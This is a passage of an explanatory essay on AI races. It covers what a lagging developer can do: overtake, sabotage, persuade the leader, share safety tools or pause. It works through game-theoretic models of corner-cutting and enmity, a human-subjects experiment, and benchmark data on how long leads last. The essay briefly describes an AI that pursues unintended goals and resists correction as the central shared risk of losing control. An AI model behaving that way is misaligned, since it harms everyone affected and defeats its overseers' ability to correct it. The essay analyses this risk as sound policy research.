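# What an AI developer that is behind can do: seize the advantage or persuade the leader to adopt safety

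## What it means to expect to come second

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build artificial intelligence that would reshape the economy or the balance of power. A developer that expects to finish second can try to overtake or stop the leader. It can also accept second place and try to make the winner's system safer, since a badly built system could harm the losers as much as the winner.

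The technology at the end of the race is usually called transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could do most of the world's paid work, at about the cost of hiring people, would qualify. So would a system that replaced human scientists in developing another technology with effects on that scale, or a surveillance or weapons system that had such effects itself. Because the definition depends on effects, a developer could finish the race with a system that lacks many human abilities.

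The leader is the developer closest to transformative AI at a given time. A lagging developer is behind the leader and expects to stay behind. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B. A is the leader, and B is a lagging developer as long as it sees no way to close the gap. If B had a new training method that it expected to put it in front by the summer, it would be behind but would not be a lagging developer.

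### Why second place could cost more than usual

In an ordinary market, coming second costs money and little else. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that Edison grew rich from electricity, and Benz and Ford from cars, without changing the balance of power between countries, and that every developed country now has both technologies. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has them or does not. The essay argues that AI is more like the stealth bomber, where the countries behind had slightly worse aircraft. Similarly, an AI developer two years behind has a somewhat weaker model and can advance by copying or stealing. A short lead would be decisive only if AI, past some threshold, improved itself almost overnight. Nobody would then have time to check the system between one level of ability and the next, so the winner would probably lose control of it.

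That leaves out much of the middle ground. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling and nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the usual pace, A's three months would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. That could give A a serious military advantage, but it wouldn't guarantee that A could rule the world.

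Some analysts fear that the first state to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent and could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes, and that others expect espionage to erode the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, likewise question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. According to *Pause from behind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, even a second-rate superintelligence could be extremely useful to its owner if the transition is slow and the technology favours defence.

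B may still race, because it acts on what it expects to lose. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI altogether.

The main difference between this race and a commercial one is the risk of losing control of an AI. An AI might pursue goals its designers did not intend and resist correction, and the damage would spread beyond the country that made it. A carmaker gains customers when its rival sells unsafe cars, but B would gain no such advantage if A lost control of its system, and might not survive. B therefore has a stake in how carefully A works, even if B would gain nothing from A's success.

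B could also cause a catastrophe itself, even if A gets through safely. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe until its systems cross a capability threshold. After that, they are a separate source of global risk. The model also assumes that the follower builds safety knowledge at only half the leader's full-speed rate.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the two problems together, with several labs competing for the rewards of leading while exposing one another to a common hazard. In the baseline, the risk of catastrophe is 75.0 percent when labs race and 4.1 percent when they coordinate. Removing the contest for first place, before changing anything else, closes more than 90 percent of that gap. Within the model, most of the extra danger therefore comes from the prize for leading, and far less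 from each lab's disregard for the harm it imposes on others. The percentages depend on the calibration and are not forecasts.

### Lead time, safety tax, cutting corners and enmity

"Three months ahead" can mean two things. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, how long the leader could halt and still be in front. Catch-up time can be much shorter than calendar lag because the leader's discoveries spread. B might be where A was five months ago and need only three months to draw level.

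From here on, lead time means how long the lagging developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. In the example it is three months. Real estimates are of the same order. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows a leading company two to nine months. Lead time matters to safety because A can use it for extra work without losing first place.

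The safety tax is the extra time, money or performance a developer gives up to do that work. If A needs six weeks to test and repair its system, the tax is six weeks, and A keeps about half its lead. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. Most people expect a tax somewhere in between, where a rival's behaviour can change whether a developer makes its system safe.

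Cutting corners means skipping safety work in order to move faster, as B would do if it dropped its own six weeks of testing to gain on A. *To regulate or not* (2019) puts this into a simple model. A careful developer pays a cost *c* and advances at speed 1; a careless one pays nothing and advances at some speed *s* greater than 1. The arithmetic for B follows directly. If A has *T* months of work left at normal speed, B has *T* + 3, and B finishes first only if

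*s* > (*T* + 3) / *T*.

With a year to go, B has to work 1.25 times as fast as A, and with three months to go, twice as fast. A modest cut in safety work early on might therefore be enough for B to win the race, while a late attempt to overtake would need something much more drastic.

In that model, the disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This fits a firm gambling with its own product, but not the case that matters here, where a disaster could also harm others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, assumes that a disaster harms both competitors, so B's shortcut endangers A as well. The time B saves may not improve its position either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, when one company cuts its safety testing and the others do the same, they all end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly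 the order they started.

How much risk B will run to beat A depends on how bad B thinks it would be for A to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls this enmity, *e*. It assigns a value of 1 to a developer's own safe success, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − *e* to a rival's safe success. At *e* = 0 the developer does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a safe victory by the rival is as bad as a disaster.

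Suppose B could pick the winner. A's system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and B's has a 70 percent chance. If B's enmity toward A is 0.2, A's victory is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to B, slightly more than the 0.70 B would get from winning. If the enmity is 0.5, A's victory is worth only 0.45, so B prefers to win with its own, riskier system.

Enmity varies between pairs of rivals and need not involve hatred. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. Enmity can also exceed 1, though Armstrong and colleagues leave such values out of their model. *Pause from behind* describes a lagging developer that thinks the leader so evil that it would rather see AI take over.

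### Developer B's options

B can do one or more of the following:

- overtake A, by finding more money, chips or talent, or by cutting corners;
- hold A back, through sabotage, threats or control of its supplies;
- persuade A to take more care;
- give A safety tools and research that make care cheaper;
- stay close behind A in order to have influence over it and over the rules;
- pause, merge with A or help it.

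B can try to change who wins by overtaking A or holding it back. This makes sense if B thinks it would build more safely than A, or if its enmity toward A is high, but it can do harm in either case. When A sees B gaining, A has less lead time to spend on safety.

Persuasion and safety tools are meant to make the winner build more safely without changing who wins. LessWrong credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between being willing to accept the "alignment tax", the extra time and effort that safety requires, and reducing it. Persuasion does the first and safety tools do the second. Suppose the leader, A, needs six weeks for safety work but is prepared to spend only four. B, the developer behind, can give A evidence that the other two weeks are worth it, or share a testing method that gets all the work done in four. Sharing a method depends less on A's goodwill, but the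 method has to work on A's system, which B may not know well.

Pausing and helping also aim at safety, since both give up B's chance of winning so that A can go more slowly or do the work better. A merger goes further by changing who controls the winning project. B's people and investors would own part of it, which would also lower B's enmity.

Staying close to the leader is the hardest strategy to classify. B does it to affect how safely others build, through its example, a say in industry standards or influence with governments, but the means are the same as for overtaking. B has to build systems nearly as strong as the best in the world, so A cannot easily tell whether B is a conscientious rival or is waiting for a chance to overtake. Karnofsky's later essay *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects among four useful kinds of work,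 and acknowledges that many of its readers assume such projects do net harm.

B can combine some of these options. For example, it could stay near the front while handing over its safety research. Other options conflict. B would have trouble persuading A of anything after sabotaging A's data centre.

### When B is a company and when it is a state

A company is limited to commercial means. It can raise money, hire A's staff, publish research, sign contracts and lobby. Breaking into A's network would be a crime in most countries. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so even a well-meant agreement to slow down can be legally risky, and a merger may need a regulator's approval.

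A company that comes second usually loses the money, prestige and market power that Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, lists as the winner's gains. Those losses can be severe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that commercial pressure could push labs into a race to the bottom, and quotes OpenAI's charter on the fear of a race late in AI development without time for adequate precautions.

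Money, however, can be divided, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to firms that promise in advance to share extreme profits. Before a clear leader emerges, such a promise can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. B already knows it is three months behind, so it is late to make such a deal.

A state has more forceful means. It can subsidise its own chip industry and block exports to a rival's, as the United States did to China in 2022. It can also use spies, hackers and, as a last resort, missiles. International law forbids most uses of force, but no court or police can reliably make a great power obey, so the practical limit is retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear powers, going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they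 do not rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

If the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lagging state could also lose its independence, which is harder to share than profit. A lagging company in the leader's own country would lose its market but keep the protection of that country's laws, as long as those laws still bound the winner.

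Whether A and B are companies or states also affects B's gentler options. If both are companies in the same country, their government can make both bear the safety tax, so B can ask for a law when it cannot persuade A. Two states have no such authority over them. If A is an American company and B is the Chinese government, B has to convince the company, and probably Washington as well, that its evidence is more than a trick to slow A down.

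## How being behind changes the willingness to take risks

So far, A's system has had a fixed 90 percent chance of being safe and B's a fixed 70 percent. In a real race, both developers choose how careful to be, and each considers what the other might do. Game theorists, who study such choices mathematically, look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

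Three game-theoretic models bear on what a developer does when it is behind. Their results differ on whether the danger rises or falls when that developer catches up, mainly because it has different options in each model while it is in second place.

### The lead sets the leader's caution

The oldest of the three models, by Armstrong and colleagues, is the source of the term enmity. It has *n* teams, which could be companies or states. Each team's capability is fixed during the race, but the team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner builds an AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, it has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of disaster. As before, a team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a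 rival's success, where *e* is enmity.

Suppose A and B know each other's capability, and A leads by an amount *d*. To win, B has to set its safety more than *d* below A's. If A's safety level is *s*, winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to B, and letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). B is therefore content to lose as long as

*s* ≤ *d* / *e*.

A chooses this level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is the most careful A can be without letting B overtake it, and being less careful would add risk with no benefit.

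Suppose A leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. A's safety level is then 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. B could beat A by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, but that would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to B. A's victory is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B, so B stays behind. If A's lead doubled to 0.4 or enmity halved to 0.25, A could raise its safety to 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20 percent.

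In this version, B's presence causes all the danger, even though B never builds anything or wins. A cuts corners because B is close enough to overtake A if A is careful.

Real developers know less than this about each other, so Armstrong and colleagues work out two more cases. They assume that each developer's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking. When *µ* is close to zero, risk-taking determines who wins, and in the only equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

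In the first of these cases each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses the safety level

*x* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a limit of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, that is half its capability. A team at 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.4, and a team at 0.2 would choose only 0.1. The weaker team takes more risk because it is probably behind and has little chance of winning otherwise. The most capable team still wins, though, so a weak team's recklessness does harm only when all its rivals are weak too.

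In the other case no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, it gains *se*/*µ* per unit trimmed, because it is more likely to win in a rival's place. It also loses 1/*n* per unit, because it might have won anyway and would now win with a more dangerous system. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

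With *µ* set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to stay in contention, and a leader that learns a rival is close cuts corners to stay in front. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, knowing everyone's is safer. With an enmity of 1 and *µ* raised to 2, the risk is 33 percent if teams know only their own capability and 42 percent if they know everyone's.

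Extra teams usually raise the risk too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first against four rivals than against one.

In this model, B's influence on A depends on how close B is and how much B minds losing. If B fell further back, A could be more careful. But no team can wait, because each chooses its safety level once and one of them then builds an AI, however dangerous it is.

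### When B gambles

Stafford and colleagues let the players wait. Their model has two states, each with one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology. In every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version to use.

A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a level 1 version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has only the level 1 version, which it does not yet understand well. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster, so both states have a reason to wait to deploy until they reach that level.

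If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random. If an attempt fails harmlessly, the other state gets its turn or the race continues. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and each state gets −1 in a disaster. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each.

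Now put A at level 2 and B at level 1. A simplified version of B's decision shows what matters. Assume that if B does nothing, A wins safely, which costs B *e*. Let *w* be the chance that an attempt by B ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and *h* the chance of disaster alone. If B tries, its expected loss is *h* + (1 − *w*)*e*. That is smaller than *e* if

*e* × *w* > *h*.

Suppose B's technology has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, so that *w* is 0.4. B gambles if its enmity is above 0.25. If B's technology is worse and has only a 5 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, B gambles only if its enmity is above 0.67. With a 1 percent chance of winning, the threshold rises to 0.91.

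Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model, where B's choice also depends on what A does. Enmity and the quality of B's technology can partly substitute for each other, but B doesn't gamble if its technology is hopeless or if it hardly minds losing.

They compare this with runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level are unlikely to cut a corner if the judges might catch them, because either could win honestly. A runner who is far behind gives up, because even a shortcut would not be enough. A runner who is slightly behind is the most likely to cheat, because he can still win, but only by cutting the corner. The analogy leaves out that a cheat who is caught loses only his own race, whereas a disaster in the model harms both states.

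This is why B can become safer by catching up. At level 2, B can deploy a system as powerful as the one it had at level 1, but it now understands that system better. Say the risk of disaster in each attempt falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while *w* stays at 0.4. If A and B are level and both keep using the safer version until somebody wins or causes a disaster, the chance that the race ends in disaster is 0.01/0.4, or 2.5 percent. If B gambles from behind and A uses its safer version, each is equally likely to end the race. B's attempts end it in disaster a quarter of the time and A's 2.5 percent of the time, so the overall risk is about 14 percent. (Both figures ignore any further gain in knowledge along the way.)

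However, catching up does not always make B more cautious. If enmity is low or B's technology is poor, B would not deploy anything while it is behind. Once it catches up, it has a real chance of winning and may start taking risks.

If two level states both wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Deploying the safer version is better than waiting if *e* × *w* is more than twice that version's risk of disaster. With the figures above, an enmity of just over 0.05 is enough. Stafford and colleagues therefore find three ranges of *e* × *w*. When it is very small, nobody takes a risk, whether the states are level or not. In a middle range, a tie is more dangerous than a gap. Above that range, the lagging state gambles and the gap is more dangerous.

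If the leader, A, expects the developer that is behind, B, to deploy something reckless, A may add to the danger by deploying a riskier system itself to end the race before B can cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues liken this to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it fears what will happen if it waits. The prospect of B acting recklessly can therefore make A less careful even when B is no closer to winning.

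Their proof of the three ranges requires the safer version to be very safe, the riskier one to be moderately risky, and knowledge to advance either slowly or quickly. Their calculations suggest that the pattern extends well beyond those conditions, and it still holds when they add more states or remove the perfectly safe third level. Where the model allows several equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk, so real states that fail to coordinate could face a higher risk.

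Enmity is the only factor whose effect is always in the same direction, with more enmity increasing the risk whenever it makes a difference. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn outsiders against taking the results as a reason to help B catch up or to help A pull away. Either could reduce the risk in the right circumstances, but they think reducing enmity may be more effective.

### When A stops and B keeps racing

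In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady speed *g*, which is less than 1, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually exceed it.

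There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once the firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard rate, or how often disasters tend to happen, stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above the threshold. If the firm pauses, the risk remains until the threshold rises to the level of its existing system. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

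Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Development has no direct cost. If neither firm had to worry about disaster, both would race.

What the firms do depends on how the hazard compares with two amounts. A firm that races gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than one that keeps level with the threshold. If both race, each gains profit at an extra rate of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), since the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. If one firm slows down while the other races on, the slower firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm. Their main result covers three cases:

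- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold cannot keep to it permanently.
- If it lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not.

These equilibria are plans for every situation the firms might face. In the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing plan, their speed depends on their positions. If the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then move with it. If they are level and slightly above it, they both pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race because waiting would take too long.

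When one firm is ahead, the leader picks the best time to stop, which may be immediately, later or never. The follower always races until it catches up.

This plan for restraint still has B racing, partly because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. While A is ahead, B's progress raises B's profits without adding to the risk, so B would gain no safety by slowing down.

The other reason is that the further back B is, the more A gives up by waiting. A firm with a long lead earns more than it would if its rival were level, and it loses that advantage if it waits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that when a follower slows down, stopping to wait becomes less attractive for the leader.

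In one numerical example of A's decision, A starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and B starts at 0.10. B would need 0.1 units of time at full speed to reach A's present position, so A's lead time is 0.1. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, so the firms are in the middle case.

If both firms race from the start, A's expected profit is 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit. If A instead keeps to the threshold, B catches up, and both then keep to it, the same formulas give A about 0.370. But if B keeps racing after it catches up, so that A has to start racing again, A gets only 0.340. A will therefore hold back if it expects B to stop at the threshold, and race otherwise. B behaves the same way in both cases until it reaches the threshold.

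With the same figures, A does better by keeping to the threshold than by racing permanently only if its lead time is below about 0.29. With a longer lead, A would lose too much by waiting, even if B were certain to stop once it caught up.

In this model, a follower (B) that wants the leader (A) to show restraint should get close to A and convince A that it will stop once it is level. If B openly stopped racing while still behind, A would have less reason to slow down. But A cannot tell whether B is racing to catch up and stop or racing to overtake. B's promise is believable only if A knows that B, once level, would rather keep to the threshold than race.

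B's ability to race can also help to enforce a pause, because without it B could not threaten to race if the other firm broke the pause. Fudenberg and Koh consider an arrangement in which two equally advanced firms keep to the threshold, and both race forever if either breaks away. If the hazard's upper limit is low enough, this works whenever pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together.

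Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, when the hazard is higher and when the firms care more about future profits. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. The main results assume that each firm can always see the other's capability, and hidden progress makes pacing harder.

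### Whether it helps if B catches up

| Model | Can B cause a disaster from behind? | What happens as B catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with all capabilities known | No, because only the winner builds an AI and A always wins | A becomes less careful |
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes, by deploying a technology it does not understand | Risk falls if B was gambling, and otherwise tends to rise |
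| Fudenberg and Koh | No, because the hazard depends only on the leader | A has more reason to stop, if it expects B to stop too |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models treat luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. The leader, A, can keep B from winning by being slightly less careful, so when B is close behind, only A becomes more reckless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, B can win by chance with a worse system. A cannot rule that out, so B has a reason to try to win.

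The effect of a close rival also depends on whether both developers can wait for better safety knowledge. If someone has to build an AI now, the rival can only make the leader hurry. But if both can wait, the rival might agree to wait too, and Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on that possibility.

What B should do depends most on whether its own systems are dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh count only the leader's capability as a source of danger, which is reasonable while A stays on the safety threshold, since B is then below it. It is less reasonable when both are above the threshold, A by a wide margin, because it implies that two firms with unsafe systems pose no more danger than one. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower becomes a separate source of risk once its systems cross a certain level. If that is right, B adds to the danger by racing past the threshold, and the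 case for catching up before stopping is much weaker.

The models also treat rivalry differently. In the two older ones, more enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. The nearest equivalent in Fudenberg and Koh's model is *β*, the rate at which a rival's progress cuts into a firm's profit. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, a higher *β* makes it easier for two firms that are level to keep pacing, because racing together earns them less. It has the opposite effect on a leader with a follower some way behind, because the leader loses more by letting the follower catch up. A company that worries about market share may therefore respond differently from a state that would see its rival's victory as a catastrophe.

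Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion than Fudenberg and Koh. In Tan's model, making the disaster worse does not slow the race. Each player compares deploying now with waiting, but if it waits, its rival deploys and exposes it to the same disaster. The harm from the disaster therefore cancels out of the comparison, which leaves only the advantage of being first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting conditions, in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

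Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater hazard encourages pacing, because in their model the leader, A, can reduce the risk by stopping. The systems of B, which is behind, add no danger, and B may also stop when it catches up. Tan assumes that the rival is already pressing ahead and that second place is worth almost nothing. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race starts and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of coming first.

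How much B gains from caution therefore depends largely on whether A would go ahead regardless of what B does. If A would, B's caution does not protect B from A's mistakes, although it still avoids adding B's own. If A is prepared to stop, B can gain by showing that it would stop too.

### An experiment with paid players

All of these results assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead observed how people behave. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. They collected the data between June 2024 and July 2025 and published the results in July 2026.

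In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

Players also earned a little in every round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 units more that round, whatever the other player did.

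Players who made Unsafe moves and then won or tied could suffer a setback at the end, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players facing a 90 percent maximum to choose Safe more often than players facing 60 percent, but found practically no difference (*p* = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

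The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. From the second round on, unsafe play averaged 64 percent in this group, compared with about 56 percent in each of the other groups.

The prize helps to explain why even a 90 percent maximum deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half of it. At the 90 percent maximum, that move carries a setback risk of only 10 percent, not much more than the risk of just under 7 percent at the 60 percent maximum.

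The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han carried out after their hypotheses had failed. They analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind were more likely to choose it. This result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.048), and only when the analysis adjusts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the estimate is smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113).

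The direction of the effect is not stable either. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate reverses, and being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler model, in which the effect of position does not depend on the previous moves, also gives a weak estimate in that direction.

The effect of being behind was also hard to separate from players' existing attitudes to risk. Everyone moved at one of two fixed speeds, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival. Players who were behind would therefore tend to be the more cautious ones, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when losing. An experimenter would have to put some players behind at random to isolate the effect.

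The rival's last move was a better predictor. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were more than twice as high in the simpler analysis and about 80 percent higher in the fuller one (*p* = 0.002). This result also weakens in a regression that allows for each pair's overall tendency to play Unsafe. The odds are then only about a third higher, and the result narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057).

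Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. Some players always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others start with one or the other and then repeat their rival's last move. The simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the three groups, but it doesn't test the effect of falling behind, because the simulated players don't consider their position in the race.

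For B, whether developers copy each other's shortcuts may matter more than who is ahead. If they do, B could provoke A into cutting corners by cutting corners itself, even from well behind. Players in the experiment saw every Unsafe move their rival made, but a company or a state would often have to guess whether its rival had skipped a safety test.

The experiment differs most from a race to transformative AI in that its risk was private. A setback wiped out the winner's earnings but did not harm the other player. A player who had fallen behind could not catch up if the rival chose Unsafe in every remaining round. That player could also choose Unsafe in those rounds and collect the extra 1.4 units each time without risk, because setbacks never happened to losers. Stafford and colleagues find that lagging states can still be the more dangerous ones when each bears only its own risk, but nobody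 then has the motive of moving first to stop a reckless rival from causing a shared disaster. The experiment cannot show whether people who fall behind would still choose Unsafe if their own shortcut might ruin both sides.

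## Mistakes about who is ahead

Each of B's options depends on its belief about how far behind it is. If that belief is wrong, B may cut corners to overtake a rival it has already passed. It may pause so that A can slow down, just as a third developer is about to overtake them both. Or it may spend months persuading A to adopt a safety measure while the real leader, whose best system is still secret, continues without that measure.

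### How long leads last

Developers can compare released models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no model since has led for as long. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

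The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the top model changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Those figures count models, so a change can be a company replacing its own model. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, begins with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December. Google took the record at the end of March 2025, so OpenAI had held it for more than six months with two models.

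The margins are often too small to show who is ahead. In Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.00, each with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between the two models equals about a week of progress.

Recalculating the index can move a model further than that. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.35 points in an earlier Epoch AI table and has since gained nearly two points, equivalent to about seven weeks of progress, without a new release. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in the earlier table but is behind it in the later one.

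Larger gaps are easier to see but still hard to convert into time. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. An earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

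These lags are measured in calendar time, and the followers might need more or less time than that to catch up. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

Public rankings also miss models that developers are still testing internally. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. For the last 16 days before the release, Google held the record on Epoch's list with 144.63 points. On its release, o3 scored 147.06. OpenAI may have improved o3 after announcing it, so it is unclear exactly when it passed Google's model. But OpenAI was probably ahead in early April, when the public scores still showed Google in first place.

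In that case rivals at least knew that o3 existed. Developers seldom publish scores for unannounced models, so outsiders have a few examples of the gap between internal and released models but no regular measurement of it.

### What secrecy does to risk

If B could see A's internal models, it would make fewer mistakes about its position, but it might not behave more safely. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader who learns that a rival is close may cut corners to stay ahead.

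Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, extend that model to races in which luck matters. There are two states, and the payoffs are unchanged. A state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but the higher score no longer guarantees victory. If A's score is higher than B's by *d*, A's chance of winning is

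1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

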